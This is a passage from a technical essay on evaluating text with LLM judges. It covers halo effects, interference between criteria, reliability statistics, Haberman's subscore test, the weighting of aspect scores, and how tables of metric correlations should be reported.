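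The researchers also trained the models to resist interference. During training, a slowly updated copy of the judge reads the analysis of each item with the other items removed. Training moves the probabilities that the judge assigns to the words of its joint analysis toward the copy's. For Qwen3-8B, agreement between joint and separate verdicts on the scientific questions rose from 77% to 91%.

More consistent verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate. Before training, Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts on HealthBench agreed with GPT-4.1's in 77.3% of cases, and its separate verdicts agreed in 72.9%. After training, joint agreement fell to 73.1%. With Qwen3-14B, it rose slightly, from 79.5% to 80.6%. The researchers point out that a related criterion can provide useful context and that their method doesn't distinguish this from harmful interference.

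Two other comparisons found that it made less difference whether the criteria were scored together or separately. In the data of Feuer and colleagues, scoring them separately changed the scores greatly but preserved the ranking of the chatbots. They take this as evidence that scoring everything at once didn't cause the problems they found. But a preserved ranking doesn't show whether the correlations between criteria stayed as high, which we would need to know to assess whether the model mixes the criteria.

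Rao and Callison-Burch, who tested 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion in September 2026, also reached the same main conclusions with separate and joint judging. But these conclusions concern cost, accuracy and shared errors, so they don't show whether the scores for different criteria became more alike. Accuracy can't show this because a judge that gives every criterion the same score can be as accurate as one that makes scattered errors.

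These results can all be true, because separate requests keep a judge from carrying one score over to the next but not from reacting to an irrelevant fault in the text. When Hu and colleagues asked about each aspect separately, contradictions still lowered fluency scores by almost 3 points.

### Does the score change when the aspect changes?

A judge could avoid every halo effect by giving all texts the same score. A useful judge also has to respond when the aspect it rates gets better or worse. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measure these two requirements separately. If $J(x)$ is the judge's verdict on text $x$ and $T(x)$ is an edited version of the text, they define

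$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(T(x))] \quad \text{for edits that should not affect the verdict,}$$

$$R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(T(x))] \quad \text{for edits that should.}$$

Chen and colleagues call $S$ invariance and $R$ sensitivity. A judge that always gives the same verdict has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$, while one that reverses its verdict after any edit has $S = 0$ and $R = 1$. The average of $S$ and $R$ is 0.5 for both judges, so Chen and colleagues report the two numbers side by side.

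One study tested seven judges in four domains on one question, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits widened the claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made the claim stronger, for example by changing "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves". Control edits changed only the style. Human annotators decided whether an edit changed the correct verdict, so the test didn't depend on another model's output.

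The judges rarely changed their verdict when the style changed (invariance 0.945), but they also missed about two-thirds of the changes in meaning (sensitivity 0.319). All seven judges detected wider scope more often than greater strength, by 0.121 on average.

The high invariance is partly due to the method. The judges gave graded scores, which Chen and colleagues converted into verdicts using a cut-off. To compare the judges fairly, they chose cut-offs that gave an invariance of at least 0.90. Requiring higher invariance usually lowers sensitivity, so the sensitivity of 0.319 applies at those cut-offs and not at every setting.

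This test covers only one aspect, so it can't show whether a judge confuses several, but it does show that keeping style out of a verdict isn't enough. GPT-3.5 had a similar weakness with coherence in the test by Hu and colleagues, where swapping sentences hardly changed any score, and a halo measure wouldn't detect such a failure.

### What a reliability coefficient can hide

Researchers have also borrowed reliability statistics from educational testing to assess judges. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied one such method to seven models, using G-Eval's prompts on SummEval. They ran four versions of every prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. For each aspect, they then fitted the model

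$$P(Y_{pj} \geq k \mid \theta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk}))}.$$

The left side is the probability that text $j$ receives a rating of at least $k$ under prompt version $p$. It depends on the text's underlying quality $\theta_j$, on the threshold $\beta_{pk}$ for that rating, and on $\alpha_p$, which controls how sharply the ratings respond to quality. All four prompt versions share the same $\theta_j$, so the model can separate differences between texts from the effects of prompt wording.

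One of their two measures of consistency is marginal reliability, the share of variance that comes from differences between the texts and not from uncertainty about each text's quality:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}_j)}{\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}_j) + \text{mean}(\sigma_j^2)}$$

Here $\hat{\theta}_j$ is the estimated quality of text $j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ its uncertainty. Choi and colleagues treat 0.7 as the minimum. These are their values for four of the judges:

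| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Choi and colleagues fit a separate model for each aspect, so high reliability values across a row don't show that the judge distinguishes between the aspects. A judge that repeated its overall rating of each text for all four aspects could have high reliability in every column.

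They interpret a low value as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that the value also depends on how much the rated texts differ. If the uncertainty is 0.1 and the estimated qualities have a variance of 0.9, $\rho$ is 0.9. If the texts are more alike and the variance is 0.1, $\rho$ falls to 0.5, although the judge is just as precise. This could explain much of the consistency column, since most of SummEval's summaries have almost perfect consistency ratings. It can't explain the whole column, because GPT-4o reached 0.91 on the same summaries.

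Zhu demonstrated the problem with another coefficient, KR-20, which measures how strongly the items of a yes-or-no checklist agree. For $K$ items with an average correlation of $\bar{r}$, its standardized form is

$$\frac{K\bar{r}}{1 + (K-1)\bar{r}}.$$

Claude Haiku 4.5 judged answers to science questions against ten-item checklists. Zhu had built the answers from known statements, so the correct verdicts were certain. On the 180 answers with usable output, the judge got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong. KR-20, a reliability coefficient, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so treating it as the judge's reliability would rate this judge almost the same as one that made no mistakes. In simulations with the error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality.

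Halo can raise this coefficient. When Zhu applied random, independent errors to the correct verdicts at the judge's error rates, KR-20 averaged 0.470. With the judge's real errors it was 0.522, because these tended to occur together within the same answers and questions. In the extreme case, a judge that marked every item yes for answers it favoured and every item no for the rest would have $\bar{r} = 1$ and a perfect coefficient, but its ten verdicts would contain no more information than one.

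Feuer and colleagues report a related coefficient, Cronbach's alpha, of about 0.90 or more for correctness, completeness and style. They treat the questions as the items, so alpha measures whether scores on one criterion agree across questions, and it can be high even if the judge confuses the criteria. Zhu notes that comparing judges on a single benchmark removes the texts' influence on the comparison, but that the judge with the higher alpha may still be less accurate. Measuring a judge's accuracy requires correct answers or trusted human ratings.

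### Longer definitions

If judges confuse aspects because the prompts are vague, more detailed definitions should help. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) compares the prompts that three papers used to have LLM judges rate fluency in SummEval. One used SummEval's definition but labelled the lowest rating "disfluency", which also refers to interruptions in speech. Another used its own definition, which included spelling and word choice, and the third had none. Chehbouni and colleagues treat the mixing of aspects as a failure of discriminant validity.

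The evidence on whether definitions help is mixed, partly because the studies measure different things. Hu and colleagues tested five levels of detail, from the aspect's name alone to a definition with a description of every score. Detail helped a little, as GPT-3.5's scores for different aspects became more alike when the definitions were shorter. But the overall pattern of how its scores changed when the text was damaged was almost the same at all five levels. The model seems to have relied mainly on what it had already learned about words such as "fluency". Definitions made more difference for uncommon terms such as "non-hallucination".

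Choi and colleagues found that longer instructions made ratings of conversations more stable when the wording of the prompt changed slightly. For example, the variation between prompt versions in GPT-4o's naturalness ratings fell from 0.28 to 0.10, and to 0.01 when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Marginal reliability generally changed little, although for GPT-4o on groundedness it fell from 0.71 to 0.49 with the longer instructions and step-by-step reasoning.

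In contrast, *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that when language models scored separate traits of essays, short keyword prompts generally led to closer agreement with people than long scoring guidelines did. The paper suggests that the keywords gave the models clearer anchors for each trait. A long guideline may also mention neighbouring qualities, as the steps in G-Eval's coherence prompt do, and this could draw the judge's attention to them.

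None of these results shows that a definition can stop a judge from reacting to an irrelevant fault. A team that rewrites its definitions would have to repeat the perturbation test with the new wording, because ratings could become more stable and agree better with people's even if the judge still mixes the aspects.

### Stronger models

GPT-4 agreed with SummEval's experts better than GPT-3.5 did, with an average correlation of 0.63 against 0.52, and yet it was worse at ignoring irrelevant damage. Newer models don't show a steady improvement either. Sunkavalli's audit included several older and newer versions from the same companies, all scoring the same Portuguese essays in single responses:

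| Models, from older to newer | Halo |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, 4.5 and 4.6 | 0.15, 0.15 and 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 0.22 and 0.22 |
| Amazon Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | 0.25 and 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 and 0.16 |

Halo nearly doubled from one Nova model to the next and fell by more than half between the Llama models. The Opus models had slightly more halo than the cheaper Sonnet models. All these figures come from short answers without written reasoning, and judges that reason before they score could behave differently.

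Larger models were not clearly less prone to interference between rubric items. On HealthBench, agreement between verdicts on items judged together and the same items judged separately rose from 82% for Qwen3-8B to 89% for Qwen3-32B. On the scientific questions, it fell from 77% to 72%. Smaller models may also be more consistent when they give most answers the same score, so these figures don't rank the models by accuracy.

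Rao and Callison-Burch tried both more reasoning and more expensive models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither changed their main conclusions, and the more expensive models tended to repeat the cheaper ones' errors. Models from different companies also made the same mistakes. When Jev, the decision model that returns only probabilities, was wrong but most confident, the cheaper LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time. The expected rate was 50% if their errors had been independent.

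Shared errors weaken any test that uses several language models as independent raters. In the multitrait-multimethod table for the two versions of G-Eval, for example, a shared bias looks like real overlap between the aspects. Adding human raters or deliberately damaged texts can reveal such a bias.

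## When is one overall score the better measure?

An overall score is the better measure when someone has to choose a single system, as a newspaper does when it wants automatic summaries. Unless one system leads on every aspect, the newspaper has to decide how much consistency it would give up for better fluency. An overall score applies the same trade-off for everyone who uses it. Readers also respond to a text as a whole, and a fixed list of aspects can leave out something they care about. For example, SummEval's four aspects don't cover whether a summary is interesting.

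Aspect ratings can also contain a lot of error. Fabbri and colleagues found that SummEval's experts still disagreed most about coherence and relevance after reconsidering their scores. When an aspect's own rating is noisy, the total of several related ratings can be a better guide to that aspect. Educational testing has a precise rule for when the total is better.

### Haberman's test

Many exams report a total and several subscores, such as one for mathematics and one for science. *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2008) proposed guidelines for deciding which subscores are worth reporting. The same reasoning applies to the aspect scores of a text.

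Let $s$ be a text's coherence score and $s_t$ its true coherence, meaning the score it would get if ratings had no error. Let $x$ be the total over all aspects and $x_t$ its error-free value. We can estimate $s_t$ from $s$ or from $x$, in both cases with a straight line fitted to many texts. The share of the variation in $s_t$ that an estimate captures is the squared correlation between $s_t$ and the score behind the estimate. For the coherence score, this share equals its reliability $\rho_s$. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, derive the share for the total:

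$$\text{corr}^2(s_t, x) = \text{corr}^2(s_t, x_t) \times \rho_x$$

The first factor is how closely true coherence follows the true total, and $\rho_x$ is the total's reliability. The aspect score is worth reporting only if

$$\rho_s > \text{corr}^2(s_t, x_t) \times \rho_x.$$

Suppose the coherence score has a reliability of 0.60, true coherence correlates with the true total at 0.9, and the total has a reliability of 0.9. The right side is 0.9² × 0.9, or 0.73. The total accounts for 73% of the variation in true coherence and the coherence score for only 60%, so the total is the better estimate of coherence. The coherence score would need about 1.8 times as many ratings to reach a reliability of 0.73, by the usual formula for lengthening a test, or five to six raters instead of three.

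The result of the test depends on how reliable the aspect scores are and how much the aspects overlap. In an example with four aspects, the scores are equally reliable and have equal variances, and every two aspects have the same true correlation. If each score has a reliability of 0.60, the total is the better measure when the true correlation is above 0.65, but that threshold rises to 0.90 if each score has a reliability of 0.90.

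Subscores often fail this test. Sinharay and colleagues describe a survey of 25 exams in which 16 had no subscore worth reporting. *Methods for Examining the Psychometric Quality of Subscores* (Wedman and Lyrén, 2015) reports Haberman's finding that the scores for the two main sections of the 2002 SAT, the American college admissions test, passed, but none of the subtest scores did.

Sinharay and colleagues split an exam for future teachers into three short forms, each with ten mathematics questions and ten science questions. Science scores on the first form correlated at 0.42 with science scores on the second, but at 0.50 with total scores on the second. The total therefore predicted someone's science score on another form better than their science score did. Among 384 people who looked strong in mathematics and weak in science on the first form, only 68% scored higher in mathematics than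 in science on the second.

### Applying the test to SummEval

The factor model that Xiao and colleagues fitted to SummEval's ratings allows a similar calculation for one rater. Expert 1's relevance rating loaded on the relevance factor at 0.79, so it accounts for 0.79², or 62%, of the variation in true relevance. Their coherence rating loaded on the coherence factor at 0.90, and the two factors correlate at 0.86. The coherence rating therefore accounts for (0.90 × 0.86)², or 60%, of the variation in true relevance, almost as much as the relevance rating does. If the two ratings are put on the same scale and averaged, the average accounts for 76%.

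The coherence and consistency factors, however, correlate at only 0.51, so Expert 1's coherence rating accounts for only about 21% of the variation in true consistency. These figures are approximate because they come from a fitted model and describe the ratings before rounding to whole numbers. They suggest that merging coherence with relevance would lose little information in SummEval, while merging either with consistency would lose much more.

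Averaging an aspect score over many articles doesn't necessarily make it worth reporting. Sinharay and colleagues call it a common misconception that average subscores are worth reporting because errors cancel in group averages. Errors in the total score cancel too, so the average subscore may still add nothing to the total. Anyone who reports aspect scores for whole systems would have to run the test on system averages.

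### What the test assumes

The calculation assumes that rating errors are unrelated to one another and to the true scores, so Sinharay and colleagues can use the covariance between two observed subscores as the covariance between the true ones. This assumption is often reasonable for a multiple-choice exam. But when one person or one language model rates all the aspects of a text, a halo effect pushes the errors in the same direction, and the calculation counts that shared error as real overlap between the aspects.

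In the invented example of Anna and Ben, Anna's coherence and fluency scores correlate at 0.50 and have a reliability of 0.85, which suggests a true correlation of 0.50/0.85, or 0.59. Comparing Anna's scores with Ben's gives an estimate of 0.20/0.55, or 0.36. A researcher who used only Anna's scores would overestimate the overlap between the two aspects and might wrongly discard the fluency score. The test is therefore safer when different raters score different aspects. Averaging repeated scores from an LLM judge can reduce random error, but it doesn't remove a halo effect that appears every time.

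Haberman's total is also a sum of many answers, which is partly why it is reliable. A single rating of "overall quality" lacks that advantage, so the case for a total built from several ratings doesn't automatically extend to it. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested how steady such single ratings are by having language models rate each response ten times. At least one rating in five differed from the most frequent one. Most ratings were high and close together, so small fluctuations mattered and ties were common.

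### A change in one aspect alone

The test compares average accuracy over many texts. An estimate can do well on average because most coherent summaries are also relevant and fluent. It can still be badly wrong about a summary that breaks this pattern.

Sinharay and colleagues describe an invented candidate, Mary Poppins, who scored 12 out of 30 in mathematics, where the average was 19.4. Her total was 75, close to the average of 78.6. The estimate of her true mathematics score is 13.1 from her mathematics answers but 18.3 from her total, so the total almost completely hides her one weak subject. Mathematics was the only subscore on this exam that passed Haberman's test, so here the rule would have kept the useful score. But a total can also hide a weakness in an aspect that fails the test.

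Consider four aspects whose scores each have a reliability of 0.60 and equal variance, with a true correlation of 0.8 between every two aspects. A team then changes its system so that true coherence falls by one point and nothing else changes. The table shows how three estimates of coherence respond on average:

| Estimate based on | Variation in true coherence captured | Fall in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
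| Coherence score alone | 60% | 0.60 |
| Total of the four scores | 71% | 0.21 |
| Coherence score and total together | 75% | 0.38 |

The total estimates the coherence of a typical text better than the coherence score does, but it reflects only about a fifth of this change. Perturbation tests reveal the same weakness in single-score metrics.

The last row follows Haberman's suggestion of combining the subscore with the total. For Mary, the combined estimate is 14.4, much closer to her own mathematics result than to the estimate from her total. Sinharay and colleagues recommend such combinations because they are often more accurate than either score alone, but concede that the public may not like a reading score that depends partly on writing. In text evaluation, a coherence score that depends partly on relevance will also make the two aspects look more alike than they are.

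### The weights inside a total

Anyone who combines aspect scores into an overall score has to choose how much each aspect counts. Two systems in SummEval show how much the result can depend on that choice. The ratings come from Fabbri and colleagues, and the totals are calculated from them.

| | Bottom-Up | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 2.73 | 3.63 |
| Consistency | 4.25 | 3.40 |
| Fluency | 4.42 | 3.97 |
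| Relevance | 3.38 | 3.30 |
| *Mean, equal weights* | 3.70 | 3.58 |
| *Mean, coherence counted twice* | 3.50 | 3.59 |

Bottom-Up scores higher than GPT-2 with equal weights but lower when coherence counts double. GPT-2 leads by 0.90 on coherence, while Bottom-Up's leads on the other three aspects add up to 1.38. The order reverses once coherence counts more than 1.38/0.90, or about 1.53, times as much as each other aspect. The ratings do not determine whether that weight is too high. A news site that publishes summaries unedited might care most about consistency and prefer Bottom-Up, while someone who rewrites the summaries anyway might prefer GPT-2's better organized drafts.

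When aspects have equal weights, those whose ratings vary more between systems have more influence on the total. The variance of the systems' average ratings is 0.33 for coherence and 0.27 for consistency, but only 0.12 each for fluency and relevance, so coherence influences the total more than fluency does.

If one system is at least as good as another on every aspect and better on at least one, it gets the higher overall score under any set of positive weights. This relation, which economists call Pareto dominance, holds for 75 of the 136 pairs of systems in SummEval. Improve-abs, for example, has the lowest average on all four aspects, so it comes last under any such weighting. For the other 61 pairs, some choice of weights would reverse the order.

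Those 61 include every pair among the five systems with the highest means: BART, LEAD-3, T5 and the two versions of Pegasus. With equal weights, BART leads the simple LEAD-3 baseline by about 0.01 points. If consistency counts three times as much as each of the other aspects, LEAD-3 comes first. Many of these gaps are also too small to mean much. An overall score built from these ratings can reliably separate weak systems from strong ones, but the order at the top depends on the weights and on rating error.

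### Rating the parts and combining them

A judge who gives one overall rating also weighs the aspects, but without showing how. Making the steps explicit might bring the result closer to people's overall preferences. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *DnA-Eval*, using pairs of responses that people had already compared. A language model scored both responses on three or more aspects, in a separate request for each aspect. Where the dataset didn't supply the aspects, the model proposed three itself. It also proposed percentage weights after seeing the question but not the responses. A calculator then computed the weighted sums, and the response with the higher sum counted as the better one.

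The table gives agreement with the human choices in percent, including ties, first for direct overall scoring and then for the combined aspect scores:

| Dataset | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (following instructions, difficult pairs) | 29.8 → 33.5 | 70.8 → 77.1 | 29.8 → 34.2 | 32.9 → 39.2 |
| InstruSum (summaries made to a request) | 49.0 → 60.0 | 38.0 → 53.0 | 53.0 → 60.0 | 17.0 → 25.0 |
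| MT-Bench (varied questions) | 58.0 → 59.8 | 67.8 → 65.3 | 53.8 → 56.3 | 53.8 → 56.8 |
| FairEval (varied questions) | 53.8 → 56.3 | 46.3 → 51.3 | 46.3 → 46.3 | 52.5 → 52.5 |

Combining aspect scores raised agreement in 13 of the 16 cases, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in one. The gains were largest on InstruSum, where the human annotators had no list of criteria. Asking the model for an explanation before its overall scores was less reliable, although for Mistral it did better than the aspect method on three of the four datasets.

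Li and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 39.6%. That figure is for GPT-4 on FairEval, which has only 80 questions. On the 66 questions that people had not called ties, GPT-4 agreed with people on 28 (42.4%) with direct scoring and 39 (59.1%) with weighted sums. On the 14 ties, the number of agreements fell from nine to two. Weighted sums are seldom exactly equal, so some of the improvement may come from breaking ties in the direct scores.

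A language model can produce useful aspect scores and still combine them badly. When the model received the aspect scores and chose the overall scores itself, agreement usually fell. For ChatGPT on InstruSum, it dropped from 60% to 43%, which was lower than with direct scoring.

These models are now old, and newer work suggests that stronger judges gain less. In *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) had judges compare the importance of each pair of criteria on a scale from 1 to 9, then calculated weights from the answers. If correctness is three times as important as style and there are no other criteria, correctness gets a weight of 0.75 and style gets 0.25. In one version, a judge's stated confidence also affected the weights.

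He and colleagues used 620 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, a test in which one response in each pair is known to be better. For gpt-oss-20b, the weakest of their four judges, accuracy on a ten-point scale rose from 69.8% with direct scoring to 75.4% with weighted criteria that took confidence into account. Mixing that result with the direct score raised accuracy to 77.6%. For the strongest judge, Qwen3.5-35B, direct scoring reached 87.4%, and the versions with criteria reached 85.5% to 87.2%. The researchers suggest that capable models may already balance the criteria internally. On a five-point scale, however, a mixture did slightly better than direct scoring even for this judge, at 87.0% against 85.7%. JudgeBench labels the better response by an objective standard, so these results concern accuracy more than readers' taste.

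Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, found no consistent advantage for separate criteria. They compared two language models with people on student essays and on responses to instructions. On the responses to instructions, GPT-4o's overall ratings agreed with people's at a tau of 0.54. On separate yes-or-no questions, agreement was 0.46 when GPT-4o received each question in its own request and 0.17 when it received them all in one. For essays, the result varied with the assignment and the criterion. Each figure compares the model's and people's answers to the same kind of question, so the results show on which kind the model agrees more with people, but not which kind leads to a better overall judgment.

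Huynh and colleagues also checked how well people's aspect ratings reproduce people's overall ratings. For three essay assignments, counting one essay as better only if it dominated the other across the aspects, tau was 0.59, 0.66 and 0.68. For the responses to instructions, comparing the share of "yes" answers with the overall rating gave 0.53. Even human aspect ratings, combined in these ways, only partly reproduce human overall ratings. For the essays, this may be partly because different people gave the two kinds of rating, using criteria that didn't fully match. The same experts gave both for the instructions, so the likelier problem there is that the share of "yes" answers counts every requirement equally.

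GPT-4o's aspect ratings of the essays agreed with its own overall ratings more closely, at 0.75 or above. The model may apply one clear standard of essay quality, or its aspect ratings may partly measure overall quality instead of the separate aspects.

How a judge splits up an evaluation can matter more than whether it splits it up at all. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) studied judges that decide whether an answer is fully supported by a reference, partly supported or unsupported. An answer that leaves out half of the reference should count as partly supported. On ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions, GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of these incomplete answers when it split each answer into claims and checked them, because those claims don't include what the answer omits. It recognized 87% when it split the reference into claims and looked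 for them in the answer.

Overall judging with a rubric that mentioned completeness had a total accuracy of 72% on ASQA, between the 57% and 93% of these two. On TruthfulQA, where the bad answers were common misconceptions, checking the answer's claims was as good as overall judging or better. Zhang built the labels automatically and studied factual claims rather than aspects, but aspects can fail in the same way. If people's overall preference depends on something the aspects leave out, no weighting of the aspects will recover it.

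In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, language models' overall essay scores agreed better with human scores when the prompt included detailed guidelines, whereas short keywords worked better for scoring separate traits. A comparison that uses the same style of prompt for both kinds of score may therefore put one of them at a disadvantage.

### Four ways of asking people about a summary

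All these comparisons treat a human preference or rating as the target. For summaries, that target can move a great deal with the question. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, introduced RoSE, a collection of rated summaries, and compared four protocols on the same 100 news articles:

- In the first, people rated a summary from 1 to 5 without seeing the article.
- In the second, they saw the article and rated how well the summary covered its important content.
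- In the third, they rated how similar the summary's content was to that of a reference.
- In the fourth, they checked which single facts from the reference appeared in the summary.

For the last protocol, the researchers first broke each reference into small facts. If the reference for the palace story contained three facts (a guard slipped, he dropped his rifle, and a tourist filmed him), a summary with two of them would score 2/3.

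| System | No article | With article | Similarity to reference | Facts from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 0.268 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 0.367 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 0.429 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 0.295 |

GPT-3 ranks first under the two protocols without a reference and last under the two with one. A developer could accurately report either result as "the human ranking", but neither settles which system writes the best summaries. Summaries score higher under the protocols with a reference if they resemble the CNN/DailyMail references, and people who rated those references without being told to compare them with another text liked them less than any of the four systems' summaries.

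The first two protocols have a different weakness, which is that raters seem to have let a general liking for certain summaries affect their answers to a question about content. Across 12 systems, including BART and BRIO, average ratings with and without the article correlated at 0.93, although only raters who see the article can tell whether a summary covers it. In a study of four annotators, a person's ratings with the article correlated more with their own ratings without it (0.40) than with other people's ratings with it (0.19). Across the 12 systems, both sets of average ratings also correlated strongly with summary length, at 0.88 and 0.83, but length alone can't explain GPT-3's first place because its summaries were as long as BART's on average.

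This weakens the argument that an overall rating is better because readers judge texts as wholes. Such a rating may accurately record what readers like at first sight, including length and style, but still poorly measure whether a summary served its purpose. That is a serious defect when people will rely on the summary in place of the article, though not when a developer wants to predict first impressions.

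Raters also agreed more on narrow yes-or-no questions than on broad ones. Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.75 for checking facts, compared with 0.35, 0.22 and 0.27 for the three kinds of rating from 1 to 5. But the fact-checking result depends entirely on which facts the reference contains, so high agreement doesn't make it the right measure of quality.

This disagreement also affects how well metrics correlate with human ratings. ROUGE-1 had a system-level tau of 0.84 with ratings of similarity to the reference but −0.21 with ratings made from the article. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a human protocol that captures the quality the metric is meant to measure. They also recommend treating length as a separate aspect, since systems with nearly the same ROUGE score can differ in length by 40%.

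### Overall ratings and marked errors in translation

Evaluations of machine translation use both kinds of human judgment. A Direct Assessment rating, usually from 0 to 100, covers the whole translation. The rater decides how much a clumsy phrase matters compared with a mistranslated one, and that decision can't be recovered from the rating. Some raters are harsher than others, so evaluators commonly rescale each rater's ratings to the same average and spread before combining them.

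Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) makes the weighing explicit. An annotator marks each error, assigns it a type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and judges its severity. A formula then adds up the penalties. In a common version, the penalty is 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one.

Suppose one translation has a major mistranslation and another has four minor grammatical errors. Their penalties are 5 and 4, so the second translation scores better. If a major error carried a penalty of only 3, the first would score better. The MQM total depends on weights just as SummEval's average does, but anyone who disagrees with them can recompute it from the marked errors. The same annotations give separate scores for meaning and language. A Direct Assessment rating can't be reweighted or separated in this way, though it is quicker to collect and annotators need less training.

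This extra information matters when adequacy and fluency rank two systems in opposite orders, which Shayegh, Peter and colleagues found for a quarter to a third of system pairs. The choice then depends on whether the user would rather accept errors of meaning or errors of language. For all other pairs, any total that gives positive weight to both aspects ranks the systems in the same order as either aspect alone, so a single accurate score is enough to choose the better system.

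## How should a metric be reported that cannot rate aspects?

A single-score metric can stay in a table of aspects if readers can see that its row compares one score with several sets of human ratings. The usual table doesn't make this clear. Here it is for ROUGE-1, COMET and COMES, the evaluator with one output per aspect, with the system-level values of Kendall's tau for SummEval's 17 systems:

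| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| COMET | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| COMES | **0.69** | **0.72** | **0.58** | **0.72** |

The first two rows each describe one ranking of the systems, while the third describes four. Two metrics with the same value in a cell can still rank the systems differently. ROUGE-1 and COMET both have a tau of 0.5240 with fluency, but COMET orders 22 more pairs correctly for coherence, so the two metrics must order at least 22 of the 136 pairs differently.

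### Empty cells, one overall column, or a clearer heading

Leaving the aspect cells empty for ROUGE-1 and COMET prevents the misreading, but it removes useful baselines. Readers wouldn't find out, for example, that the relevance output of COMES orders only three more pairs correctly than COMET does.

A single column for overall quality suits COMET, which predicts overall ratings. But SummEval has no human overall rating to compare COMET's scores with, so the result would depend on which substitute the researcher chose. A single column also doesn't show which faults a metric misses.

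The label "overall quality" suits ROUGE-1 less well, because ROUGE-1 measures the words a text shares with a reference. A high score may reflect only a shared topic, as Deutsch and Roth (2021) argue, so "word overlap with the reference" is a safer name for a ROUGE-1 column than "content quality".

The remaining option is to keep all four correlations under a heading such as "Correlation of this one score with human ratings of". This takes more space, and anyone who quotes a single cell can leave out the heading. It is still the best choice for a paper that tests metrics, with an extra column for overall quality if the dataset has such ratings.

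A paper that uses ROUGE-1 to test a new summarizer usually has no correlations to report. It should give the score once, under the metric's own name. A higher score means that the new summaries share more words with the references. If the paper didn't measure fluency or coherence, it should say so.

### The revised table

Five rules turn the usual table into a clearer one:

1. Give every score its own row, so that an evaluator with four outputs takes four rows.
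2. State what each score computes or was built to predict.
3. Label the columns as human ratings.
4. Compare every score with every aspect, including those it wasn't built for.
5. Add an interval to each correlation, and mark missing results as missing.

The table below applies these rules to the same data. Brackets show approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the printed correlations with a formula explained below.

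| Score | What it computes or predicts | Human coherence ratings | Human consistency ratings | Human fluency ratings | Human relevance ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Word overlap with a reference | 0.25 (−0.10 to 0.55) | 0.53 (0.23 to 0.74) | 0.52 (0.22 to 0.74) | 0.41 (0.08 to 0.66) |
| COMET | Overall quality of a translation | 0.57 (0.29 to 0.77) | 0.24 (−0.12 to 0.54) | 0.52 (0.22 to 0.74) | 0.68 (0.43 to 0.83) |
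| COMES, output 1 | Coherence | 0.69 (0.45 to 0.84) | missing | missing | missing |
| COMES, output 2 | Consistency | missing | 0.72 (0.50 to 0.85) | missing | missing |
| COMES, output 3 | Fluency | missing | missing | 0.58 (0.30 to 0.77) | missing |
| COMES, output 4 | Relevance | missing | missing | missing | 0.72 (0.50 to 0.85) |

Krubiński and Pecina leave out twelve correlations, so readers can't check whether the coherence output correlates more strongly with coherence than with relevance. G-Eval's coherence score, for example, failed this check.

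Krubiński and Pecina do print a full set for the news summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had people rate. Among these ratings, accuracy is closest to SummEval's consistency, and coverage is closest to its relevance.

| Score | Human overall ratings | Human accuracy ratings | Human coverage ratings | Human coherence ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| COMET | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
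| COMES, coherence | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.23 | 0.26 |
| COMES, consistency | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| COMES, fluency | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| COMES, relevance | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

ROUGE-1 agrees with the coherence ratings better than the coherence output of COMES does, and that output tends to rank the better systems slightly lower overall. A typical table would have reduced the four COMES rows to one, showing only the cells that compare each output with the ratings for the same aspect.

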